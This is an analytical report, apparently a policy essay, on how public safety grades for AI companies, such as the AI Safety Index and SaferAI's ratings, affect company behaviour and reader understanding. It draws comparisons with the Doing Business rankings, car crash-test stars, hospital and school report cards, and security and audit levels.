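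That may understate the ranking's influence. The Bank introduced it gradually, publishing lists of the best and worst performers a year earlier, and governments need time to change laws. The estimated effects would also build up, because each year's level carries over into the next. The paper's coefficients imply that costs would eventually fall by about 15% and procedures by about 9%.

Many of the legal changes were real. The share of countries where an entrepreneur could start a business in about a week rose from under 5% in 2002 to nearly a quarter in 2014. But the World Bank measured the rules as written. Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison with surveys of firms, which found the rankings largely unrelated to what happened in practice. Some firms in countries ranked low for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries ranked high. A government could therefore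 improve its rank by rewriting a procedure that local firms had never followed. AI raters who score published frameworks face the same problem.

Governments had some reason to worry about a poor rank. Doshi and colleagues asked 150 American investment professionals how likely they were to recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. Everyone saw the same four economic facts, based on India's economy. Some also learned that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, and others that it ranked 130th.

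| Comparison | Difference on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ranked 30th rather than 130th | 1.13 points higher |
| No rank given rather than ranked 130th | 0.98 points higher |
| Ranked 30th rather than no rank given | 0.15 points higher (not significant) |

In the experiment, the poor rank put investors off, while the good rank had almost no effect. Real investors have far more information than the experiment provided, so the effect on actual investment is probably smaller. The experiment also didn't test the Bank's score, which might have influenced investors as much as the rank did.

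In January 2018 the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, hinted that staff had manipulated Chile's ranking in the Doing Business index for political reasons, then retracted the claim. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, thought the accusation probably wasn't credible, but they didn't find the Bank's numbers credible either.

The Bank did cancel the report in September 2021, because of manipulation of other countries' data. It had suspended publication in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. WilmerHale, a law firm it hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the Bank's leadership. China came 78th in the 2018 edition and would otherwise have been 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when the data were changed, rejected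 the findings about her role.

An absolute score wouldn't have prevented this, because the staff changed the underlying data. But a ranking makes small changes more tempting, since a slightly better score can move a country up several places. The Bank was also in an unusually awkward position because the governments it ranked were its own shareholders. SaferAI had a milder conflict of interest, which it disclosed, when it scored G42's framework after helping to write it.

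### Car-safety stars

Euro NCAP, a European programme that governments and motoring organisations support, has crash-tested new cars since 1997 and awards them up to five stars. A car earns stars by meeting published requirements, so every car could in principle get five.

Carmakers initially complained that Euro NCAP's requirements were too severe for any car to earn four stars for protecting adult occupants. The Volvo S40 earned four within months, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five. An AI company that calls a standard impossible to meet may be right, but the carmakers' example shows that the company's claim alone is not sufficient evidence.

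Once most new cars did well, Euro NCAP made the test harder, and it has kept doing so, usually after giving manufacturers several years' notice. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005. Fiat was still selling the same basic design in 2017, when it got no stars in a retest because Euro NCAP by then expected much more, including technology that helps drivers avoid crashes. Readers therefore have to check the year of a rating to know what its stars mean.

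The improvement was at least partly real. Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared the stars with Swedish crash records in 2002 and found that the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating. They found no such difference for minor injuries. This shows that the stars reflected how well cars protected people from serious injury, but not that they caused carmakers to build safer cars. The European Union introduced compulsory crash tests for new models in 1998, and safety technology was improving anyway.

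Some carmakers have also designed for a test rather than for crashes in general. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group that runs its own ratings, began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough for a good rating. Drivers were safer, but several manufacturers had evidently done less for the untested passenger's side.

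A rated company may neglect an aspect of safety because no test or indicator covers it. Car testers could discover this by crashing another car, but AI raters mostly read documents, so they have fewer ways to find out.

### Technology companies that nearly all fail

Ranking Digital Rights is a closer parallel to the AI ratings. Since 2015 it has scored large internet and telecom companies on what they disclose about privacy and freedom of expression. The criteria are fixed and come from human rights standards, so the scores are absolute, although it also ranks companies by them. In the first edition, which covered 16 companies, the best score was 65%. In 2020, after it had added many indicators, including some on algorithms and targeted advertising, Twitter came first with 53%.

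Ranking Digital Rights sends companies its preliminary findings for comment, and many have published clearer policies despite years of low scores. Telefónica, for instance, disclosed enough by 2019 to overtake Vodafone as the highest-scoring telecom company. A rating that nearly every company fails can therefore still encourage improvement, provided that companies can gain points below the pass mark.

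The effect on users is harder to judge. Publishing more is an improvement when the aim is disclosure, but a written policy doesn't guarantee that a company protects its users, and it may not last. Twitter came first again in 2022, with a score of 56% based on its policies before Elon Musk bought it that October. By the end of the year, it had laid off much of its staff and dissolved the outside council that advised it on safety.

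This evidence does not measure the ratings' effect. Ranking Digital Rights covers most of the largest companies, so there are few comparable unrated ones, and new privacy laws were also pushing companies in the same direction.

### Answering the survey

More companies now answer the Future of Life Institute's survey than in July 2025:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
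| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | No | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | No |
| Total | 3 of 7 | 5 of 8 | 5 of 9 |

The institute has sometimes overstated companies' participation. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". Five was the highest number so far, but three of them had already taken part in July.

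The Index may have influenced Meta. In December 2025 the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that the industry was taking the Index more seriously and that Meta was the only American company not to answer its survey (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). Meta answered the next survey, but by then xAI had stopped, although it had taken part since the first edition and ranked fourth in December.

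Tegmark told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and that the number taking part "shows that they care". The companies probably do care about their grades, but answering the survey is itself an indicator in the Index and takes very little effort. It is the response that can most confidently be attributed to the Index, because there would be no survey without it, though it is weak evidence that anyone is safer.

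### What became of the advice

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave each company a few suggestions for raising its grade "with relatively modest effort". A year later, the results were mixed:

| Company | Some of the advice in July 2025 | Situation in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Published |
| Google DeepMind | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Not published, but some related information available |
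| Meta | The same, and test models more thoroughly | Not published, but some related information available; more testing |
| xAI | The same, and bring its draft safety framework up to Anthropic's and OpenAI's | No policy; fuller framework, graded D against their B- and C+ |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | Publish the safety framework it had promised | No framework |
| DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework | No framework |
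| All | Publish a first plan for controlling the most advanced AI | "No explicit safety strategy" even at the three leaders |

Companies were more willing to publish policies they probably already had than to write new plans. Z.ai had told the institute by December 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but it still got an F in that area in July 2026. Reviewers described its habit of deferring to the government as "complete passivity".

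The Future of Life Institute found that published whistleblowing policies offer several ways to report a concern, some of them anonymous, but that even the leading companies score at or near zero on how they investigate reports and check that the system works. Reviewers also thought that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match their policies. Meta's policy, for example, scored reasonably well while the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticizing it.

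Companies haven't reliably kept up good practices after earning good grades, either. The institute praised Anthropic in July 2025 for its human uplift trials, but a year later the company hadn't run one on its flagship model. It still came first overall, so dropping the practice did little harm to its grade. This resembles the case of Lewis and Carlos's well-rated firms, although an AI company has a simpler reason to skip such trials, which are slow and expensive.

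### Frameworks that got weaker

SaferAI gives companies much more detailed advice than the Index does, but companies do not seem to write their frameworks to please SaferAI. If they did, the next versions should have scored higher. Instead, within about two months of the July 2025 ratings, xAI had softened its promise to notify law enforcement and Google DeepMind had lost marks for vaguer definitions.

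Stelling and colleagues couldn't find a clear justification for some of these changes. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. Google DeepMind may have thought its new definitions were better, in which case it was either willing to accept a lower score for them or wasn't thinking about the score.

The Index's grades were a confusing signal about the most important retreat, Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause promise. The grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ in December 2025, before the withdrawal, to B- in July 2026, after it. Other parts of the framework may have improved enough to justify the higher grade. Still, a company that looked only at the grade would conclude that it could drop a demanding promise and make up for it with more detail elsewhere.

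According to *Board reform versus profits*, a study of how ratings affect corporate governance, firms give public ratings a lower priority than their established profit goals, which would explain this pattern. Publishing a whistleblowing policy hardly affects an AI company's profits, while a company that pauses development could lose its position in the market. One would therefore expect grades to produce more documents and fewer pauses, and so far they have been accompanied by both.

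### Rebuttals

Few companies have publicly disputed their grades. When Reuters asked about the December 2025 results, Google DeepMind said it would keep innovating on safety as its models advanced, and xAI sent what seemed to be an automatic reply: "Legacy media lies".

Mistral gave a more substantial answer after coming last in July 2026. It told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

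Part of this is a fair objection to the standard, because several indicators suit a company that runs its own models and can monitor their use. Monitoring is harder once customers run the models on their own computers. But openness doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework, testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or protecting whistleblowers. Customers can add controls for their own use, but they can't stop someone else from downloading the same model and removing its safeguards.

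Mistral could make this argument because the Index lists its indicators, so a company can say which ones it considers unfair. If the Index had published only a ranking, Mistral could not have objected so specifically.

### What the grades may have caused

The December 2024 Index gave Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI very low grades for having no safety framework. The grades may have added some pressure to publish one, but they clearly weren't enough by themselves. Meta published a framework and xAI published a draft within about two months, but all three companies had already promised in Seoul to publish by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu AI still has no framework, despite the same promise and the same grade.

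Laws, rather than grades, may explain later changes in company policy. The Future of Life Institute itself notes that five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious risks, which may have encouraged Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy followed press reports rather than a bad grade.

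Laws and grades may be more effective together. Chatterji and Toffel found that firms in highly regulated industries responded most strongly to poor ratings, perhaps because a firm with a bad reputation has more to fear from its regulator. Stelling and colleagues likewise expect AI companies to respond most when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. If so, the same grades could have more influence as the new laws take effect, and it would become even harder to tell whether the grades or the laws had caused a change.

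Researchers could still learn more about the effect of grades by comparing the graded companies with Microsoft and Amazon, which have published safety frameworks but aren't graded by the Index. If the graded companies improved faster on the Index's indicators, the grades would be a plausible cause. Sharkey and Bromley's results suggest that this comparison would underestimate the effect, because ungraded companies may also improve when they see their rivals graded.

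The institute could also compare practices within each company. It could choose at random which of several equally feasible improvements to recommend, then check a year later whether companies had adopted the recommended ones more often than the others. Four recommendations for each of nine companies would give it 36 to track, which might be enough to detect a large effect. Companies would still face pressure from laws, competitors and journalists, but that pressure would apply equally to the improvements the institute had not recommended.

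## How readers understand letters, numbers, ranks and levels

Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's score in the AI Safety Index fell by 0.03 and its grade dropped from a C+ to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, but it kept its C. Someone who saw only the letters would think OpenAI's score had fallen and Google DeepMind's had not. Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, which is 0.04 short of a B-.

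On the Index's scale, a C starts at 2.0, a C+ at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7, and the Future of Life Institute rounds scores down. If it rounded to the nearest letter grade, six of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition would get a higher grade. Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would still have an F, missing a D- by about 0.02.

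A company's letters for the six domains can even move in the opposite direction from its score. Between the Future of Life Institute's December and July editions, Google DeepMind's letter fell one step for safety framework and rose two for information sharing, while its other four letters stayed the same. The average of its six letters, converted back to numbers, rose from 1.88 to 1.95. Its actual score fell by 0.07 because the domain scores also shifted within the range that each letter covers.

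### Can so few reviewers support a difference of 0.03?

If four reviewers grade each of the six domains, the overall score is an average of 24 grades. When one reviewer lowers one grade by a single step, the overall score drops by between 0.012 and 0.017. Two such changes would account for roughly all of OpenAI's fall.

Reviewers also disagree. Suppose their grades for the same company in the same domain have a standard deviation of 0.5, or about a step and a half. The standard error of the overall score is then about 0.10 (0.5 ÷ √24). All three leaders are close to a grade boundary, so an error of that size could change their letters. If a very large pool of experts would give OpenAI 2.28, a fresh panel the size of the actual one would give it a C+ or better about 42% of the time. On the same assumptions, a fresh panel would give Anthropic at least a B- about 34% of the time and put Google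 DeepMind below a C about 46% of the time.

The 0.5 is a guess, since the institute keeps individual grades confidential, but the answer hardly depends on it. The standard deviation would have to be about 0.05 for a change of 0.03 between two independent panels to be twice its standard error. Neighbouring letters are at least 0.3 apart, so the reviewers would have to agree on almost every grade for the standard deviation to be that small. Keeping the same reviewers makes comparisons steadier, and six of December's eight stayed for July, but they may not have been equally strict both times.

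The panel's scores can support conclusions about larger differences. With the same assumed disagreement, the gap between two companies has a standard error of about 0.14. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is more than two and a half times that, and OpenAI's lead of 0.27 over Google DeepMind is nearly twice. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful. The true standard errors may be smaller, because a reviewer who is strict with everyone lowers all the scores without changing the gaps between them.

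The institute could print a margin of error beside each score. It could also keep a company's letter grade the same until its score changed by more than that margin, although two companies with the same score might then have different letter grades.

### Ranks and the scores beneath them

Readers of the Index get a rank, a score and a letter together, so it matters which they use. Pope (2008) studied a similar case in *Reacting to Rankings*. Every year the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* lists the top 40 to 50 American hospitals in each of several specialties, with a percentage score next to each rank. Pope compared the lists with hospital records from California and a sample of other states. The patients were on Medicare, a public insurance programme mainly for older people, which let them choose among hospitals fairly freely.

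A hospital that rose one place in the ranking for a specialty treated about 0.9% more non-emergency patients in that specialty. A hospital that rose one place among the ranked hospitals in its own state treated nearly 7% more. Ranks changed by an average of 5.5 places a year, so a typical hospital gained or lost about 5% of these patients because of the ranking.

Pope checked in three ways whether patients were responding to the magazine's rankings or to improvements in the hospitals that they had noticed on their own. Emergency patients, who have little chance to compare hospitals, didn't follow the rankings. Other patients responded after a new list came out, with no clear response before, even though the data behind it were already one to three years old. The effect of rank also stayed about the same size when Pope held the published score constant.

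That last result matters most for safety grades. Pope illustrates it with two University of California hospitals. In 1998 the San Francisco hospital fell from sixth to eighth place for digestive disorders, behind the Los Angeles hospital. Between 2002 and 2003, the gap between their scores changed by the same amount, but their ranks stayed the same. Patients who read the scores should have reacted equally to both events. On average, though, patients (or the doctors who referred them) reacted to changes in rank, even though the more informative score was printed alongside.

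The rank also reflected medical care less than readers might have assumed. *U.S. News* described the score as one third reputation among doctors, one third death rates and one third other features, such as the number of nurses. In the scores for 2000, reputation explained over 95% of the variation and death rates less than 1%. Reputation varied far more between hospitals than the other two parts did, so it largely determined the total score.

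The AI Safety Index has a milder version of this problem. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, but the July 2026 grades range from B to F for governance, a spread of 3.0 grade points, and only from D+ to F for existential safety, a spread of 1.3. Governance therefore affects the companies' order more. A reader who cares most about existential safety learns little about it from the ranking, because all the companies' grades in that domain are close to the bottom.

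The layout of a ranking can change how much it influences readers. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) studied the U.S. News college rankings. When the magazine printed explicit ranks, a college that rose one place received about 1% more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically, their rank had no effect. Readers still had the quality data and the method for calculating the ranks, but applicants didn't work them out themselves, even for a decision as expensive as choosing a college.

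The Future of Life Institute lists the companies it grades from best to worst, which encourages people to read the table as a ranking even if the scale is absolute. Alphabetical order would probably draw more attention to the grades, but it would make the leader harder to find.

### Letters and bad news

Raters like letter grades partly because most people are familiar with them. Twenty American states have at some point graded schools or school districts from A to F, and supporters usually argue that parents understand those grades at once. In *Making the Grade*, Henderson and Davis (2024) suspected that this familiarity might make a bad grade influence people more than a good one does.

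A telephone survey of 1,001 adults in Louisiana tested whether letter grades change people's opinions of their local schools. Interviewers told a random group of respondents the letter that the state had given their school district, then asked everyone to grade their local schools. Hearing that the district had an A didn't detectably improve people's opinions, though the estimates were noisy. People who heard that it had a C were less likely to give the schools an A. A second experiment, which used rankings instead of letters, didn't produce the same lopsided pattern.

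Louisiana had earlier rated districts with stars, so Henderson and Davis could also compare surveys from the two periods:

| Pupils at grade level | Old rating | New rating | Difference in residents' opinion under letters (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 40% | "Academically unacceptable" | D | 0.41 lower |
| 75% | Three stars out of five | A | 0.23 higher |

Different cutoffs partly explain the second row, since the same test results went from a middling number of stars to the top letter. The first row is more surprising, because people thought worse of schools given a D than of schools called "academically unacceptable", even though a D sounds kinder. The surveys were years apart and other things may have changed, but the direction fits the experiment.

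The observational studies of New York hospitals that Pope reviews had less consistent results. The state published death rates for heart surgery, and researchers tracked what patients did. One group found that hospitals with poor ratings lost patients but those with good ratings gained none. Another found no change in market share.

If readers of AI safety grades respond as Louisianans did, Mistral's F will hurt it more than Anthropic's B+ for information sharing will help Anthropic. Readers who worry about catastrophes have good reason to give bad news more weight, but this makes letter grades a weak way to reward a company for improving.

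Readers may also miss a change in what a letter means. Michigan State University (2025) describes a case from New York City, where officials in 2010 capped the number of schools that could get an A, in effect grading partly on a curve. Many schools' grades fell, although their pupils weren't necessarily doing worse. Parents became less satisfied, apparently because they thought the schools had got worse.

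Format can also alter how far apart two organizations seem. In a survey experiment reported in *Informing or shaping public opinion?*, Jacobsen, Snyder and Saultz (2014) showed people the same school performance in different formats. The format changed people's average rating of the schools and the difference they perceived between better and worse ones. A rater that switches to percentages from letters, or from a 0-to-5 scale as SaferAI did, may therefore change readers' opinions without changing any judgment about a company.

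### Numbers, bars and symbols

Many readers don't understand the grades they are shown. Sander, Emmert and colleagues (2015), in *Information Presentation Features and Comprehensibility of Hospital Report Cards*, showed each of 2,027 people in Germany three report cards, chosen at random from ten used on hospital-comparison websites. Each card gave death rates after a common heart procedure, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and people had to pick the best of five hospitals.

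On an average card, 61% of people picked the correct hospital and 7% picked the worst. Only 32% were right on all three of their cards, and 14% were wrong, or gave no answer, on all three.

| Presentation | Number of cards | Share who found the best hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart with symbols, such as traffic lights | 4 | 68–77% |
| Bar chart without symbols | 1 | 65% |
| Table with symbols | 3 | 31–66% |
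| Table without symbols | 2 | 27–65% |

Symbols seem to help, but the ranges overlap a good deal and the cards differed in other ways. The two worst results both came from tables with missing values, though two other cards with missing values did much better. Marking a secretive AI company "insufficient evidence" might confuse some readers in the same way.

Sander and colleagues also collected earlier findings. Adding stars to a bar chart made it easier to understand, but adding word labels didn't. In one study of nursing homes, despite a warning at the top of the page, readers often mistook the worst home for the best because a higher percentage meant worse care. SaferAI's percentages avoid this problem because higher is always better. Publishing each company's estimated chance of causing a disaster would invite the same mistake, since a higher percentage would be worse.

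Most of the studies found that listing providers in order of performance helped people choose well, although one found that alphabetical order worked better. Taken with Luca and Smith's result, this suggests that an ordered list helps people find the best performer but also encourages them to care about differences in rank between nearly identical companies.

Numbers may work better than star ratings for identifying poor performers. *The effect of public reporting presentation on patients' decision making*, an experiment in the Chinese province of Yunnan, compared the two formats for information about doctors' prescribing. They worked about equally well for identifying good performers, but the odds of correctly identifying poor ones were 2.6 times as high with numbers. If half the people who saw stars had identified a poor performer, about 72% of those who saw numbers would have.

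Most AI safety grades are near the bottom of the scale, so this result strengthens the case for printing scores beside the letters. But with so few reviewers, small differences between the scores mean little.

Nearly all of this research is about people choosing between hospitals, doctors, schools or colleges. It shows which formats help people find the best or worst option, but provides much less evidence on whether they can tell that no option is good enough. A researcher could test this by showing people the July 2026 results as ranks, letters or scores, then asking which company is the most careful and whether any is careful enough. People shown ranks might answer the first question well but struggle with the second.

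### When a coarse grade tells readers more

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) show in *Coarse Grades* that when companies can choose whether to be graded, readers can end up better informed if a rater publishes only "pass" instead of its finer measurements.

In the model, each company knows its own quality, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Getting a grade takes the company time and trouble. Its reward equals the quality readers believe it has. Readers assume that a company without a grade has the average quality of all ungraded companies.

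If applying costs 0.4 and the certifier publishes exact scores, a company of quality 0.8 nets 0.4 by applying (0.8 − 0.4). If it stays out, readers assume it has the average quality of companies between 0 and 0.8, which also gives it 0.4. It does equally well either way, and every company below it stays out. Readers learn the exact quality of the top fifth of companies, but only that the rest are below 0.8.

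If the certifier instead publishes only whether a company's quality is above 0.5, half the companies apply. Those that pass average 0.75 and the others average 0.25, so passing is worth 0.5 to any company that can do it, which is more than the cost. A company of quality 0.55 would never have paid to publish its exact score, but it would pay for a pass that it shares with much better companies.

A third scheme, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honours grading, gives a plain pass to companies in the middle and exact scores to those at the top. The table measures readers' remaining uncertainty by the average squared difference between a company's true quality and what readers believe:

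| Scheme, with a cost of 0.4 | Share of companies that apply | Readers' average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass or fail, with the pass mark at 0.5 | 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass from 0.4, exact scores from 0.8 | 60% | 0.011 |

The coarser schemes are better here because more companies apply. When the cost of applying is very low, nearly every company applies, and exact scores are more informative than a simple pass mark. But Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that whenever grading is voluntary and costs something, either pass-or-fail or honours grading is more informative than giving every applicant an exact score. A simple pass can inform readers more than honours grading if good companies are rare and the cost is high.

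Actual labels mostly fit the theory. Only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels did. When the US Federal Trade Commission considered replacing the exact figures on its compulsory energy label with stars, it found that shoppers learned most from the expected energy cost.

The argument gives AI safety raters little reason to use coarse grades, because they don't need companies' permission to grade them. The Future of Life Institute grades DeepSeek even though the company has never answered its survey. Honours grading would be especially unhelpful now, because it distinguishes only among companies at the top of the scale. If none passed, readers would learn nothing about how the companies differ.

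The case for publishing less detail is stronger for assessments that need a company's cooperation, such as audits with access to confidential documents. A company that expects an embarrassing score of 41% might refuse to let auditors in, but agree if they published only whether it met a stated requirement. Regulators can avoid this compromise by making the audit compulsory.

### Security levels

A maturity level is a named step on a scale of practice, defined by what must be in place to reach it. One of the best-known scales in AI concerns the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at RAND, defines five security levels.

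The report identifies 38 distinct ways to steal an AI model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report then considers which of these methods each kind of attacker could manage, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations. It also gives a preliminary list of protections that would roughly achieve each security level.

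*Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, explains some of the levels in plain words. Level 1 can stop amateurs, level 3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state's hackers have made their priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by institutions whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known.

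A rating of "level 3" is therefore a claim about the world that could turn out to be false. If a criminal gang steals the model weights from a company rated level 3, either the company wasn't at level 3 or the list of protections for that level was wrong. It's hard to think of any event that would show a grade of "C+" or "60%" to be wrong.

A level also makes it easier to argue about whether a company has done enough, since people who disagree about a score of 60% may not be disagreeing about the same thing. With level 3, they can ask whether a foreign government would want to steal the model, and what would happen if it did.

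RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends its five-level security scheme from model weights to the techniques and know-how behind a model, which a thief might pick up from a short conversation. The extended scheme covers 44 kinds of attack, and each level builds on the one below. RAND calls the scheme descriptive rather than prescriptive because it sets out what protection against a given attacker requires, but not which attackers a company should be able to resist.

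A level can keep its meaning while its requirements rise, as can a standard based on a fixed risk tolerance. If AI gives a criminal gang the skills of a small intelligence agency, a company needs stronger protections to remain at level 3. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want security standards that can be updated. A rater who keeps using an old list of protections will report that a company is at level 3 when it no longer is.

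### Assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves rather than how safe the company is.

At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. The first level is current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for any developer whose models are within about a year of the state of the art. They want the leading companies to soon reach the second level, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at the whole organization. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

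An audit's level indicates how confident readers can be in the result, which is separate from how safe the company is. A company could do terribly in a second-level audit, and readers should then be fairly sure that its safety is poor. If a company does well in a first-level audit, a closer look might overturn the result. A letter grade combines safety and confidence, so an F for a secretive company may mean that reviewers found it careless or that they couldn't tell.

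The AI Safety Index relies on public documents and companies' own answers, which its publisher can't verify, so it probably falls short of even the first level. Raters could print the strength of the evidence beside the grade, for example "C+, from public documents only". Brundage and colleagues would add an expiry condition, because a finding about an AI system can become misleading within weeks if the company changes the system. Without one, people can quote a July grade in December with no warning that it may be out of date.

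### One missing item

Ladders have a well-known weakness. Take a scheme with 20 protections, four at each of five levels, in which a company reaches a level only if it has everything at that level and below:

| Company | Protections in place | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All eight at levels 1 and 2 | 40% | 2 |
| B | All twelve at levels 1 to 3 | 60% | 3 |
| C | Everything except one item at level 1 | 95% | None |

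Company C has the highest percentage but the lowest level, and which of the two is misleading depends on the item it is missing. If C lets staff open the store of model weights with only a password, a thief can ignore its 19 other protections, so the low level is accurate. If C only failed to update a staff handbook, the percentage is much more accurate than the level.

A ladder of levels suits protection against theft because attackers look for the weakest point. Other parts of safety don't work this way. For example, the lack of a whistleblowing policy is a real gap, but it doesn't stop a company's excellent tests from finding dangerous capabilities.

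Levels can also discourage partial progress, as a single pass mark does. Company A gets no credit for new protections until it has added four, while Company C can jump from nothing to level 5 by fixing one item.

Raters can reduce these problems by publishing the missing items with the level, so that the company knows what to fix. "Below level 1, one item missing" describes C more fairly than "below level 1". Raters can also give separate levels for security, testing and governance instead of one for the whole company. They can accept a substitute for a required protection if it stops the same attackers. Each exception requires a judgment, though, so a ladder with many exceptions starts to resemble grading by a panel of reviewers.

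### What each format conveys

Most of these formats can appear side by side. A rater that has a score can also print the letter and the rank without extra work, but readers won't give them equal attention.

| Format | What it conveys | What it leaves out | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Which companies are ahead of which | The size of the gaps, and whether any company does enough | A change of place looks important even when scores barely moved |
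| Score on a fixed scale | The size of gaps and of changes over time | Which practices are in place, and the margin of error unless the rater prints it | Differences of a few hundredths look real |
| Letter on a fixed scale | A familiar verdict | Differences between companies with the same letter | A tiny move across a boundary looks like a change in behaviour, and bad letters may count for more than good ones |
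| Stars or traffic lights | A quick impression of who does well | Fine differences, especially among poor performers | The worst performer is hard to pick out |
| Pass or fail | Whether a company meets one stated bar | How far above or below it the company is | A narrow pass looks like a comfortable one |
| Maturity level | What a company has in place, or which attackers it should withstand | Progress between levels, and strengths above a missing item | One gap looks like general neglect |
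| Assurance level | How far to trust an audit's findings | Whether the findings were good | A thorough audit looks like a safe company |

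## What the press and policymakers take from the grades

Many people learn about safety grades from news stories, not from the ratings themselves. Journalists covering the AI Safety Index can focus on Anthropic coming first in every edition or on no company ever scoring above a C+.

### Most headlines are about the shortfall

A sample of 25 headlines about the Index and SaferAI's ratings, from October 2024 to August 2026, suggests which story journalists prefer. It is a convenience sample, drawn from two web searches by topic, seven searches for a known outlet or headline, and some individual leads, so the exact proportions mean little. It includes a reprint only if the second outlet wrote a new headline, so it understates the reach of news agencies such as Reuters, whose stories appear in many outlets.

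| Ratings covered | Companies fall short | Who is first or last | Both | Weakened pledges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, October 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Index, December 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Index and SaferAI, July 2025 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Index, December 2025 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Index, July 2026 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| All headlines | 17 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 25 |

One of the 17, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024), is borderline because it refers only to "some" labs and opens by calling xAI the worst offender.

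The openings of the stories are similar. Eighteen begin with the shortfall, three with the leader, two with both in one sentence, and two with the weakened pledges. All three stories with a headline about rank began with the industry's failings.

Some news stories barely mentioned the ranking or left it out. Reuters's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (Kachwala, 2025) gave no ranks or grades. The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) didn't mention Anthropic's first place until the seventh paragraph. Such coverage is enough for a legislator who wants to know whether the industry is safe, but someone choosing between companies would learn little from the Reuters story.

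Two of the five headlines about the July 2026 edition, from Axios and Here & Now (*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026), focused on companies' retreat from earlier promises rather than on rank or grade. Readers can understand that news without a grading scale, and they couldn't have learned it from the overall scores, because none of the four companies' scores fell by as much as a tenth of a point.

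### The institute's own emphasis

Journalists take some of their wording from the Future of Life Institute. In the press release for December 2025, Cumming wrote that companies' practices "fall far short of emerging global standards", and Reuters quoted most of that phrase. The Independent's *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* and Denver7's *AI safety report warns industry is 'structurally unprepared' for rising risks* both quoted the institute's complaint that companies lack "concrete safeguards".

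But journalists don't always lead with what the institute puts first. The July 2025 press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), began with a change in rank, and only the second half of its full title said that every company was still falling short. All six sampled headlines from that month were about the shortfall, probably in part because SaferAI had published its own low ratings on the same day. The two-page summary of that edition, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), also differed in emphasis from the press release. It opened with modest progress and a "striking lack of commitment to many areas of safety", and TIME quoted the phrase about lack of commitment.

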